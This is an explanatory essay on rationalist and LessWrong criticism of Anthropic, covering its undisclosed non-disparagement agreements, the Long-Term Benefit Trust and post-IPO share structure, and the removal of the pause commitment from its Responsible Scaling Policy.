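# Rationalist criticism of Anthropic: candor, commitments and deference

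## Who the critics are and what they mean by trust

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They said they would put safety first, and many people who work on catastrophic risk from AI believed them. This safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and writers, gave the new company money and staff, and for some years the benefit of the doubt. Some of its members have since argued that Anthropic has not earned that trust, and that people rely on its word and judgment more than its record supports. These critics rarely claim that it behaves worse than its competitors, and some think it behaves better.

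### The forum and the writers

Most of the argument takes place on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded in 2009. Its regulars, known as rationalists, try to reason more accurately, and they do much of this publicly in long posts and comment threads. Many are also effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that says the team he leads "revived and grew" the site.

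The same team opened the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 for researchers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The Forum shares a database with LessWrong, and moderators can promote LessWrong posts to it. It has much stricter entry requirements than LessWrong. In 2021, its question-and-answer page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the number of people who could post without review at 50 to 100. Complaints about a company's conduct mostly stay on LessWrong, where Anthropic employees often answer them.

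Habryka has a dispute with Anthropic over non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which a person promises not to criticize a company. He states on his profile that he has signed no agreement whose existence he cannot mention. He calls this statement a "canary" because readers would know to ask why if it disappeared. He has a financial reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic. Lightcone depends largely on donations, needed about $2 million in donations for 2026, and had raised the possibility that Anthropic employees would soon give large sums to organizations in this field.

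Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter on AI that comes out several times a week. He reviews Anthropic's models at length, and in April 2026 he published three installments on Claude Opus 4.7. One covered the model's possible welfare, and he credited Anthropic with making that discussion possible. Zach Stein-Perlman works on AI strategy and governance and runs AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what the large developers do about safety. He criticizes other developers besides Anthropic, and in May 2024 he called Google DeepMind's safety framework "weak and unambitious". He has also raised some of his concerns directly with people at Anthropic.

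### How Anthropic became the favored lab

The founders justified building the technology they feared by arguing that some safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so somebody who cares about safety needs such models to study those problems. Funders in the safety community found this persuasive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on existential risk, led the first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also invested. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose executives were then prominent effective altruists, invested later.

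One member of the community turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, which valued the company at about $1 billion, because they didn't want to signal that another AI lab was a good idea. This person suspected that Anthropic wanted rationalists and effective altruists as investors partly because their names implied an endorsement.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit, recommended that engineers apply to Anthropic and advertised its vacancies. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic objected that the job board described these jobs as "handpicked" for the world's most pressing problems and then sent readers straight to the application page, without explaining the case against working at an AI lab. Another effective altruist, commenting on *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release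 Claude*, had noticed that newcomers to AI safety seemed to like Anthropic by default because of its association with the movement.

Senior people also moved to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, joined in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, announced later that year in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining too. Readers of his post argued about whether owning shares would bias an employee's judgment. One thought that anyone whom equity could sway on human survival was wrong for the job anyway. Another gave a better answer, that it will seldom be obvious in a given case that survival is at stake. Even honorable people rationalize when the facts are that unclear, which is why societies prefer that powerful people not have extreme conflicts of interest.

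Anthropic is now one of the leading developers of AI models. According to a company video transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison, it trains and serves them on all four major families of AI chips. It has also turned to the stock market for money. Stratechery's *Anthropic* coverage of the IPO prospectus judged the core business very profitable but warned that competition might consume the profits.

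### Trust, candor, commitment and deference

In these disputes, people often use the word "trust" to cover several ideas. To trust a company is to rely on it to act as it has led you to expect, when you would lose something if it didn't and cannot force it to. Candor means telling people the facts they need to judge you, including unfavorable ones, without being forced to. A commitment is a statement of future conduct that others may rely on and that is damaging to break. A company can drop a statement of present intent without such damage. Deference means accepting an organization's judgment where you cannot check it yourself.

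A company can be candid without making commitments, for example by announcing that it promises nothing about when it will stop training larger models. If it adds that it will put sales ahead of safety, it is being more candid, but nobody would trust it with safety as a result. Commitments don't require trust either. A buyer who doesn't trust a supplier can add a penalty clause to hold the supplier to its commitment.

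Deference is the easiest of the four to give without noticing. A lab that publishes its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them is being candid, and outsiders then need to defer to it less. They need to defer hardly at all if a company promises to pause when a model fails a named test run by an outside body. If it instead promises to pause when it judges the risk too high, they must defer a great deal, because the company decides whether it has broken its word. An engineer may trust Anthropic's leaders to be honest with her but refuse to defer to them on how hard it will be to control advanced AI, because she thinks they are sincerely mistaken.

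A commenter on LessWrong called trusting a company a sort of "type error", because Anthropic consists of executives, employees, board members and investors who each influence different decisions. The same commenter still thought that many of its staff took the leadership at its word too readily. On whether a company can be trusted at all, a reply in the thread seems right that companies make decisions, and outsiders can either count on them to do what they said or not. An organization can fail to keep its promises even if everyone in it is honest.

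### "Untrustworthy": Samin's post and the replies

That exchange took place under the community's broadest criticism of Anthropic, "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", which Mikhail Samin, a writer and campaigner on AI risk, published on November 28, 2025. He had earlier told people, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, to work on alignment at Anthropic "if you must" but to do nothing there that advances AI capabilities. In the new post, he argues that Anthropic's leaders have misled supporters and policymakers, quietly dropped promises, and moved step by step toward the positions of OpenAI, the company they left. He thinks Anthropic's staff would press them harder if they saw this.

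Samin's evidence varies greatly in strength. The strongest part compares public statements. For example, in July 2023 Dario Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require testing and audits at regular checkpoints during training. In a 2025 op-ed, he wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency", which would exclude mandatory audits. Samin also compares versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published policy on catastrophic risk.

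Samin also examines Anthropic's lobbying. Jack Clark, a co-founder who led the company's policy work, wrote that New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, posed "a real risk to smaller companies" through multimillion-dollar fines. The bill covered only developers that spend more than $100 million on computing power to train their models, and Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote it, publicly called Clark's statement misleading. On SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, Samin counts nine amendments that Anthropic requested. By his count, the legislature granted five in full and three in part, but Anthropic never sent a formal letter of support. He also says the company tried to kill the bill. A defender in the thread called that false and said Anthropic had proposed to turn a strong bill with no chance of passing into a weaker one that might pass.

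Other parts rely on what people remember of private conversations, or on sources Samin does not name. He reports, for example, that Clark pressed a congressman in December 2024 for a federal law that would override state AI laws. A reader objected that nobody could assess this without knowing what the congressman already wanted, since Clark might have been responding to someone else's plan. Samin also presented a sentence about Anthropic's strategy as an employee's words, but it turned out to be another LessWrong writer's summary from memory. He removed the quotation and apologized.

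Samin ends the post by asking anyone considering a job at Anthropic outside safety research to weigh the evidence first. He asks current staff to seriously consider whether to stop working on general capabilities, or else to push for stronger governance. One question he suggests is useful whether or not one accepts the rest of the post: can you write down now what evidence would cause you to leave?

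Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote the most substantial objection. Ngo agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that somebody should collect them, but advised readers to treat the post as a compilation of links and mostly discard its story. In Ngo's view, "untrustworthy" means very little until the critic says whether Anthropic is being compared with other AI labs, companies in general, or people in general. Leaders of labs also sometimes need to change their minds, and acting against an earlier statement does not by itself show deceit. Amodei's two positions on audits could reflect such a change.

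Ngo disclosed that about two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, that he was a friend of Habryka, and that he had recently donated to Lightcone. The shares give him no obvious motive to defend Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, though a norm against loose accusations would protect both companies.

Samin answered that a conclusion can be blunt and still be true, and that "untrustworthy" may fairly describe a whole system even if it has many parts. He asked for specific errors and offered to correct them. Ngo replied with six of Samin's sentences in which a reader could not tell what Samin knew from what he had inferred. One was that Clark "would have known" that his claim about small companies was false. Another was that Anthropic is now about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. Ngo noted that both companies sell products but might differ a good deal in headcount, in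 executives' time or in the computing power they give to research. These criticisms are fair. They don't undermine the post's documentary comparisons, but they show where it goes beyond the false or inconsistent statements on record and infers a state of mind.

The two are closer on changes of mind than the exchange suggests. Samin allows in the post that Anthropic may have had good reasons to revise its strategy, but he wants its leaders to say openly that they have done so. A company could meet this demand for candor without reversing any decision. Samin also gives a reason to suspect something worse. He writes that if the leaders were simply learning, their views should move like a random walk, but they keep shifting toward fewer constraints. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a single outside change, such as faster competition, would push many decisions the same way. Samin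 was also collecting failures, so his list would lean in one direction whatever the full record looks like.

Ngo's demand for a standard of comparison also has a partial answer. Samin says that Anthropic does better than other AI companies. It may look typical beside ordinary companies, and one reader took the whole lesson to be that nobody should take any firm's statements at face value, including Anthropic's. An OpenAI employee in the thread thought many critiques of both companies rested on "unrealistic and naive world views". Another participant cited financial auditing, where firms depend on a reputation for honesty, as proof that companies can meet a higher standard when their customers insist on it. Samin mostly judges Anthropic against its own early account of itself, and the title of his post adds a condition about governance. Read that way, he makes a fairly definite charge that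 outsiders should not rely on assurances from Anthropic's leaders unless something other than the leaders' goodwill holds them to those assurances.

Drake Thomas, who works on pretraining at Anthropic, answered a different version of the charge. Another commenter had suggested that either the leaders are faithfully pursuing the mission, or they have abandoned it and are persuading their employees that they haven't. Thomas found coordinated deceit "extremely implausible", partly because so many of the staff are the kind of people who had quit OpenAI in protest over such conduct. He thought it much likelier that leaders with broadly good intentions take some actions that harm the mission. They may hold biased beliefs about what would help, or report events selectively without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. Less committed employees may act without enough supervision, and in a large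 organization some things get overlooked.

Thomas holds Anthropic equity, half of which he has legally pledged to charity, and he has said that his social circle and secure, high-status job probably bias him more than the shares do. His point about the former OpenAI staff is good evidence against a conspiracy, which would be hard to hide from such colleagues. It is much weaker evidence against selective reporting, which needs no plan and which those colleagues may do too. This difference matters less to an outsider than to someone judging the leaders' characters, because a false impression is just as misleading when nobody intended it. Samin said that Thomas's list was closer to his own picture than the story of two worlds was, and that he hoped his post would strengthen the case for governance that does not depend on trustworthy leaders.

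## Candor: what Anthropic did not disclose

If outsiders shouldn't have to rely on the goodwill of Anthropic's leaders, they need to know what else makes those leaders keep their word. Anthropic has pointed to its employees, who can object or quit, and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects most of its board. In 2024, writers on LessWrong found that both checks came with terms Anthropic had not disclosed. At least one former employee had signed a secret promise not to criticize the company, and stockholders could override the Trust under conditions that outsiders could not read. Samin's post uses both cases.

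### The secret agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the company released most former staff from the agreement.

At the end of June, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had done something similar. Citing private information, he said he was confident that the company had offered at least one employee a "significant financial incentive" to promise never to say anything bad about Anthropic or tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was "similarly bad". He later explained that he had used "employee" broadly, to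 cover both current and former staff, in order to protect his sources.

One Anthropic employee replied that they had reread their contract and found no such terms. Another reader pointed out that this proved little, because OpenAI's staff had seen their agreement only when they left.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in early July from a new account, and Jack Clark confirmed on Twitter that the comment was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included standard non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said the company had since recognized that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since June 1. Anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, he wrote, and Anthropic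 would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added in passing that the company regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

Most of the argument that followed was about the word "unclear". Habryka asked whether it was a "straightforward lie", since the agreements he had seen stated plainly that signers could not mention the clause. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022, then confirmed that his own agreement had been "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms, and said he saw no way to misread it. He added that it wouldn't greatly surprise him if McCandlish hadn't known about it.

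In a second comment, McCandlish wrote that "we're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". He said he meant that anyone who had signed one could now say so, whatever the agreement said about secrecy. Habryka asked him to confirm outright that Anthropic had used such agreements, and offered to bet that a randomly chosen reader would take the first comment to mean that the agreements had only been ambiguous. Another commenter thought "unclear" was fair enough from a spokesperson and told Habryka he had already won.

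Habryka has the better case on the wording, because "unclear" does not describe Nanda's agreement, even if it describes some of the others. Someone who read only McCandlish's first comment would not have learned that Anthropic had forbidden anyone to mention an agreement. McCandlish may have meant to mislead, but Nanda's guess that he didn't know is at least as likely. If Nanda is right, Anthropic issued an official statement about its contracts without checking them properly.

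The timing is harder to excuse. By its own account, Anthropic started removing the terms about two weeks after the OpenAI story broke. It told the public a month later, after Habryka had forced it to address the subject. One commenter said Anthropic should have disclosed the terms when the OpenAI news came out. An announcement then would have been somewhat embarrassing, but it would have earned Anthropic a good deal of credit for candor.

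### How the terms compared with OpenAI's

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who got the terms | Departing employees in general | People offered severance, and some staff outside the US |
| What refusing could cost | Vested equity | Severance pay, but no vested equity |
| Secrecy | Signers could not reveal the agreement | The same, at least in Nanda's case |
| When staff saw the terms | On leaving | On leaving, or on hiring for some staff outside the US |
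| What prompted the change | Press reports in May 2024 | By its own account, a review that began on June 1; it announced this after Habryka's comment |

The largest difference is how much someone could lose by refusing. A person who turns down severance gives up a payment they had not yet earned, often a few weeks' or months' salary, whereas OpenAI's staff risked losing pay they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Anthropic also seems to have used the terms less widely. One person who left in mid-2023 received no such offer, although McCandlish's comments don't make clear whether people who resigned were ever offered severance on these terms.

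The two companies look much the same on secrecy, which causes most of the harm to outsiders. People who don't know that a company has paid a former employee to keep quiet won't know to discount that person's silence, and may take it as a sign that there is nothing to complain about.

The main defense was that such clauses are routine. A startup founder in the thread had received severance templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. So did the top three templates in a Google search. Companies want non-disparagement clauses because fired employees may tell their side in public, where the company cannot easily answer without legal risk. They want confidentiality clauses so that other staff don't learn the size of the payment and ask for the same. The confidentiality clause usually covers the whole severance letter,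 including the non-disparagement clause, so Anthropic could have ended up with secret non-disparagement agreements without anybody deciding to keep them secret.

This plausibly explains how the terms got there, and it makes bad intent less likely. It is weaker as an excuse, because a narrower contract would have served the same purpose. As another commenter suggested, Anthropic could have let people disclose that they had been paid not to complain about being fired, and left them free to criticize its later decisions. Anthropic also presented itself as a company that its own employees would hold to account, so it had more reason than an ordinary startup to read the boilerplate.

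Nanda was milder than most of the critics. He didn't think Anthropic had "acted that badly", and he urged people to read about what had happened before judging. He also doubted that he was the person Habryka had in mind. If he was right, Anthropic had made such an offer to at least two people.

Some of the restrictions may still apply. Nanda asked whether Anthropic would go on enforcing the agreements on subjects other than safety. Anthropic then released him from his agreement entirely, but he noted that its position on other signers remained unclear. The general assurance covers only disclosure of the agreement and criticism about safety, so a signer who wants to attack Anthropic's lobbying, for example, would be wise to get a release first. Anthropic could also dispute whether a given complaint is about safety. McCandlish also said that the company would honor its own obligations, including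 those under mutual agreements, in which both sides promise not to disparage each other.

### How the Trust elects directors

McCandlish's first comment also cited the Trust as an example of Anthropic replacing standard corporate terms with better ones. Stein-Perlman replied that the company took credit for the Trust without publishing enough to show that it worked. Elsewhere in the thread, a reader asked whether an employee could take a complaint about Dario or Daniela Amodei to someone independent of them. The answer was that executives are accountable to the board, and that the Trust would soon appoint most of the board. That accountability therefore depends largely on whether the Trust has real power.

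Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the people the company affects alongside stockholders' financial interests. Investors ordinarily choose the directors of such a company, but Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, held by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that this stock lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The last step was due in May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, if that came sooner. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the Trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024.

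Trustees own no Anthropic stock. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though Anthropic has said they do so "in consultation with" the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it acts mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

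### Could stockholders overrule it?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, May 2024) argued that outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had said in 2023 that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google held much of the stock, they might reach the threshold easily. They might not need to use this power, since trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them.

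He also worried about a second passage in the public description, under which the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could "enforce" the Trust Agreement, the contract that sets out the Trust's powers. He later reported that an independent person had told him this was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He was relieved but had not verified the claim.

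Stein-Perlman also took the secrecy as a sign that the percentages were embarrassing, because he could hardly imagine why publishing them would otherwise hurt Anthropic. The secrecy is some evidence of this, but companies also keep contracts private because of lawyers' habits or the wishes of other parties. His narrower complaint holds up better. He objected that Anthropic was asking people to count the Trust in its favor while withholding the document they needed to judge it. He did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need to step in if it failed.

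Anthropic was also slow to disclose simpler facts, such as who its directors and trustees were. Vox had reported that the Trust would elect a fifth director in the fall of 2023, but when Stein-Perlman wrote, Anthropic had not said whether it had. Days later, Anthropic announced that the Trust had elected Jay Kreps, a software executive. Two trustees whom Stein-Perlman regarded as the Trust's AI safety experts had also left, Jason Matheny in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024. He was disappointed that he had not heard about Matheny's departure sooner. Anthropic later began listing its directors and trustees on a main page of its website, which he welcomed.

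In June 2024, he obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, or charter, from the State of Delaware. He found that changing the Trust's powers in the charter required a large stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, so three directors elected by the Trust could block the change. He considered this a small improvement and said he was mildly reassured to find nothing terrible. But he could not settle the matter from the charter alone, because stockholders might have other powers under the Trust Agreement, which remained private.

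The Trust Agreement was still private on October 7, 2026, when the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) examined a newer version of the charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The writer found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the Trust Agreement. The post also showed that the Trust did not have a board majority, although it had the right to elect four of the seven directors. Kreps had resigned in May and the Trust had not replaced him, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie. The Trust could have secured a majority at any time by filling the seat.

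### What the listing documents changed

Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026. The exhibits included the trust and founder agreements, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Stein-Perlman had asked for the Trust Agreement two years and five months earlier. Its release meets his main request, but Anthropic deserves limited credit for candor, since a company that sells shares to the public has to explain who controls it.

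The listing left the Trust with four of the seven board seats, one of which requires extra approval. Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote, which the founders control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of general votes and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share, and issuing more stock does not dilute its voting power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public stockholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

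The founders also have some involvement in the choice of trustees. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) notes that the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making an appointment. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei sits on that committee under an exemption from the usual rule that its members be independent. The notice gives management a chance to object, but not a veto.

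Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did the company favors as a trustee, but a trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even without owning shares. The four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. None comes from technical AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

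### Who could reach 85%?

Removing the Trust without its consent reportedly takes 85% of stockholders' votes. A group with more than 15% could therefore block the removal, so it is very important whose shares count.

Amazon's and Google's shares do not seem to count toward a supermajority. Shortly after Stein-Perlman's post, Anthropic's general counsel told Time magazine that neither company held voting shares or would be counted. The listing kept their shares in a non-voting class, Class N. By Zinner's figures, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, or 28% together. Anthropic's charitable Public Benefit Fund holds roughly another 5% in the same class, so at most about two thirds of the stock can vote.

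The founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or 1.68 billion in all. Lichtenberg puts the fund's 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. On that estimate, the founders had about 10% of all the stock just before the listing and about 15% of the voting stock. Other investors would have needed nearly every remaining vote to remove the Trust. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, as Rijo reports, and these may have given the founders enough votes to block removal by themselves.

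After the listing, the result depends on whether the founders' special share counts toward the 85%. If it does, everyone else together has less than 49.9% of the votes, far short of 85%. The founders have 50.1% from the special share and about 7 points from their ordinary shares, so to remove the Trust they would need another 28 points, or about two thirds of the votes they don't hold. If only ordinary shares count, little has changed since before the listing, except that new shares have diluted the founders slightly. Collecting 85% would also be harder in practice, because many small stockholders never vote.

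On these numbers, Stein-Perlman's fear that big investors could easily remove the Trust looks mostly mistaken, though he had no way to know that in May 2024. The Trust seems to have a different weakness. Mowshowitz concluded from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule it. That coalition is easier to assemble than 85% of all stockholders, so the Trust's protection must depend on more than the 85% figure. The employees would probably vote through Class E, a new kind of stock for non-founder staff that has no claim on profits and carries votes on only a few matters.

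This protects the Trust from investors much better than from Anthropic's own leaders, whom the critics distrust. The employees' consent is still a real safeguard, since many joined because of the mission. But they can use it well only if they hear the case against the leadership, including from former colleagues. Under the new terms, employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock and the vote that comes with it.

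## Commitment: the promises about the frontier and about pausing

Employees can hold Anthropic's leaders to their word only if they know what the leaders promised. Critics accuse the company of breaking two promises. The first was not to push forward the frontier, the level of the most capable existing AI models. The second was to stop training larger models if its safeguards fell behind. Only the promise to pause appeared in a formal policy, and Anthropic removed it in February 2026.

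### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier". He says they offered this as a reason to worry less about them working for a company in the AI race. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (April 2026), had the same impression. He thinks Anthropic must have known that people were making major life decisions on this basis, and he saw no sign that anyone there corrected them. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026) wrote, without giving a source, that Amodei had told early investors the same thing.

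Anthropic's public statements were weaker. In March 2023, it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had held back the first version of Claude until the gap to the best public models was smaller. These statements describe an aim and a past decision, and leave the company free to build the best model later. Habryka, who also believed there was a promise, accepts that the evidence for it is "largely private" and that outsiders will find it ambiguous. When he questioned employees about what he saw as a breach, many disputed that there had been one.

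By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered Claude Opus 4.6 and the programming tool Claude Code clearly at the frontier, so Anthropic had broken the promise if it ever made one. Bloom gave his account under his own name, but it is a memory of private conversations and doesn't show that the leadership approved what employees told him. It does fit with what Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who answered Samin, told a critic in 2026. Thomas thought that "non-frontier-pushing rhetoric" had done more to recruit people worried about safety than the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had. So it seems likely that staff often gave this assurance and that Anthropic benefited. Leaving people to rely on it was a failure of candor, whether or not it was a promise by the company.

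### How the Responsible Scaling Policy changed

Bloom says once Anthropic abandoned the frontier promise, people pointed to the RSP as the reason to trust the company. The policy grew out of work Karnofsky did in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They proposed that companies make if-then commitments to pause work if a model reaches a stated capability and stated safeguards are not in place. Anthropic published its version that September, defining a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models.

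In Version 1, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to be dangerous.

Version 2, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

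In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone who copies them to run it. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees who work with the systems that process the weights. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had thought Anthropic was aiming to stop even these employees, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. He thinks the company probably meets the lower standard. He may be right about what was feasible, but a requirement does little to restrain a company that can redefine it just before it has to meet it. Mowshowitz lists among the policy's failures that its requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

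Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the promise to pause. The old pairing of capabilities with safeguards remains only as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls this the biggest change. Anthropic now promises to publish Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all of the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set revisable goals for improving safeguards. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must discuss in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

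Version 3.0 gives Anthropic much more freedom than the exception in version 2. That exception applied only if a rival was reaching the dangerous capability first. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now willing to reach it first unless its competitors have explicitly agreed to hold back. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn and said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

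Anthropic has amended the policy since then. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for models that could automate AI research or help develop novel biological and chemical weapons, along with new rules on redaction and review. None of the listed changes concerns the promise to pause.

### The charge that Anthropic broke its word

The critics' case can be put as an argument:

1. Anthropic's staff told people that the RSP bound the company.
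2. People took jobs there, or stopped objecting to it, partly because they believed this.
3. Anthropic gained from their belief.
4. It then removed the promise to pause.

If all four are true, Anthropic broke a promise that others had relied on, and it should answer for that even if it had good reasons.

Habryka is the main source for what staff said. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he reports that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Some told him that Anthropic was aiming to protect its models from state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't. He thought no AI company could protect its models that well without drastic measures, and he predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before it came due. He says staff dismissed this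 and told him to defer to the company's head of security.

He also gives a written example. In 2023, a critic on LessWrong complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause clause, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy takes". Another employee marked his agreement.

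Hubinger disputes this interpretation. He says he was answering a claim about what was in the policy, which did state the conditions, and was not saying that Anthropic would never change them. Thomas agrees that critics have taken the comment out of context. Habryka answers that the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and that this always depended on whether its leaders still wanted to. He compares Hubinger to a website owner who assures a worried user that the privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy and shares them. He adds that he and Hubinger had set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would force a pause, with no exception for changes to the policy.

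Hubinger's reading fits his words, but Habryka's fits the conversation better, because telling someone to read a rule doesn't address their doubt that the company will keep it. The claim about staff doesn't depend on this one comment, though. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Thomas goes further, writing that much of version 1 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and included himself among those who had acted poorly.

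The evidence that people relied on the promise is weaker. A commenter called aysja wrote that many had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but had seen few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. The best support again comes from Thomas, who accepts that the RSP "definitely played some role" in recruitment. Habryka describes a different kind of reliance. When people told him that the US had to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China could steal the weights. They replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. Habryka didn't rely on the promise himself, since he never expected Anthropic to keep it, but that doesn't weaken his evidence about what staff told him.

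Habryka thinks the RSP helped Anthropic by giving its employees social permission to work there and getting critics "off their back". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, told Thomas that the company had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas expected that Anthropic had used them to dismiss critics, and he partly accepted the point about recruiting. He rejected the point about regulation because he saw the voluntary policies as a trial run for laws. California and New York now require large developers to have safety frameworks, which gives his view some support, but those laws don't include the pause that made the original RSP attractive to its supporters.

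The timing also counts against Anthropic. Thomas says many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the next month. Anthropic can't be expected to announce every internal proposal, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the change only "very recently". Still, job applicants spent a year reading a pause promise that the person working full-time on the policy wanted to remove.

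### Did the right to revise make a difference?

Karnofsky's most direct defense is that the RSP was always open to revision, and that Anthropic had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. METR's original proposal contained a similar escape clause. He also denies that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, and says this revision took about a year of hard work. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and he wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that a looser rule is a betrayal.

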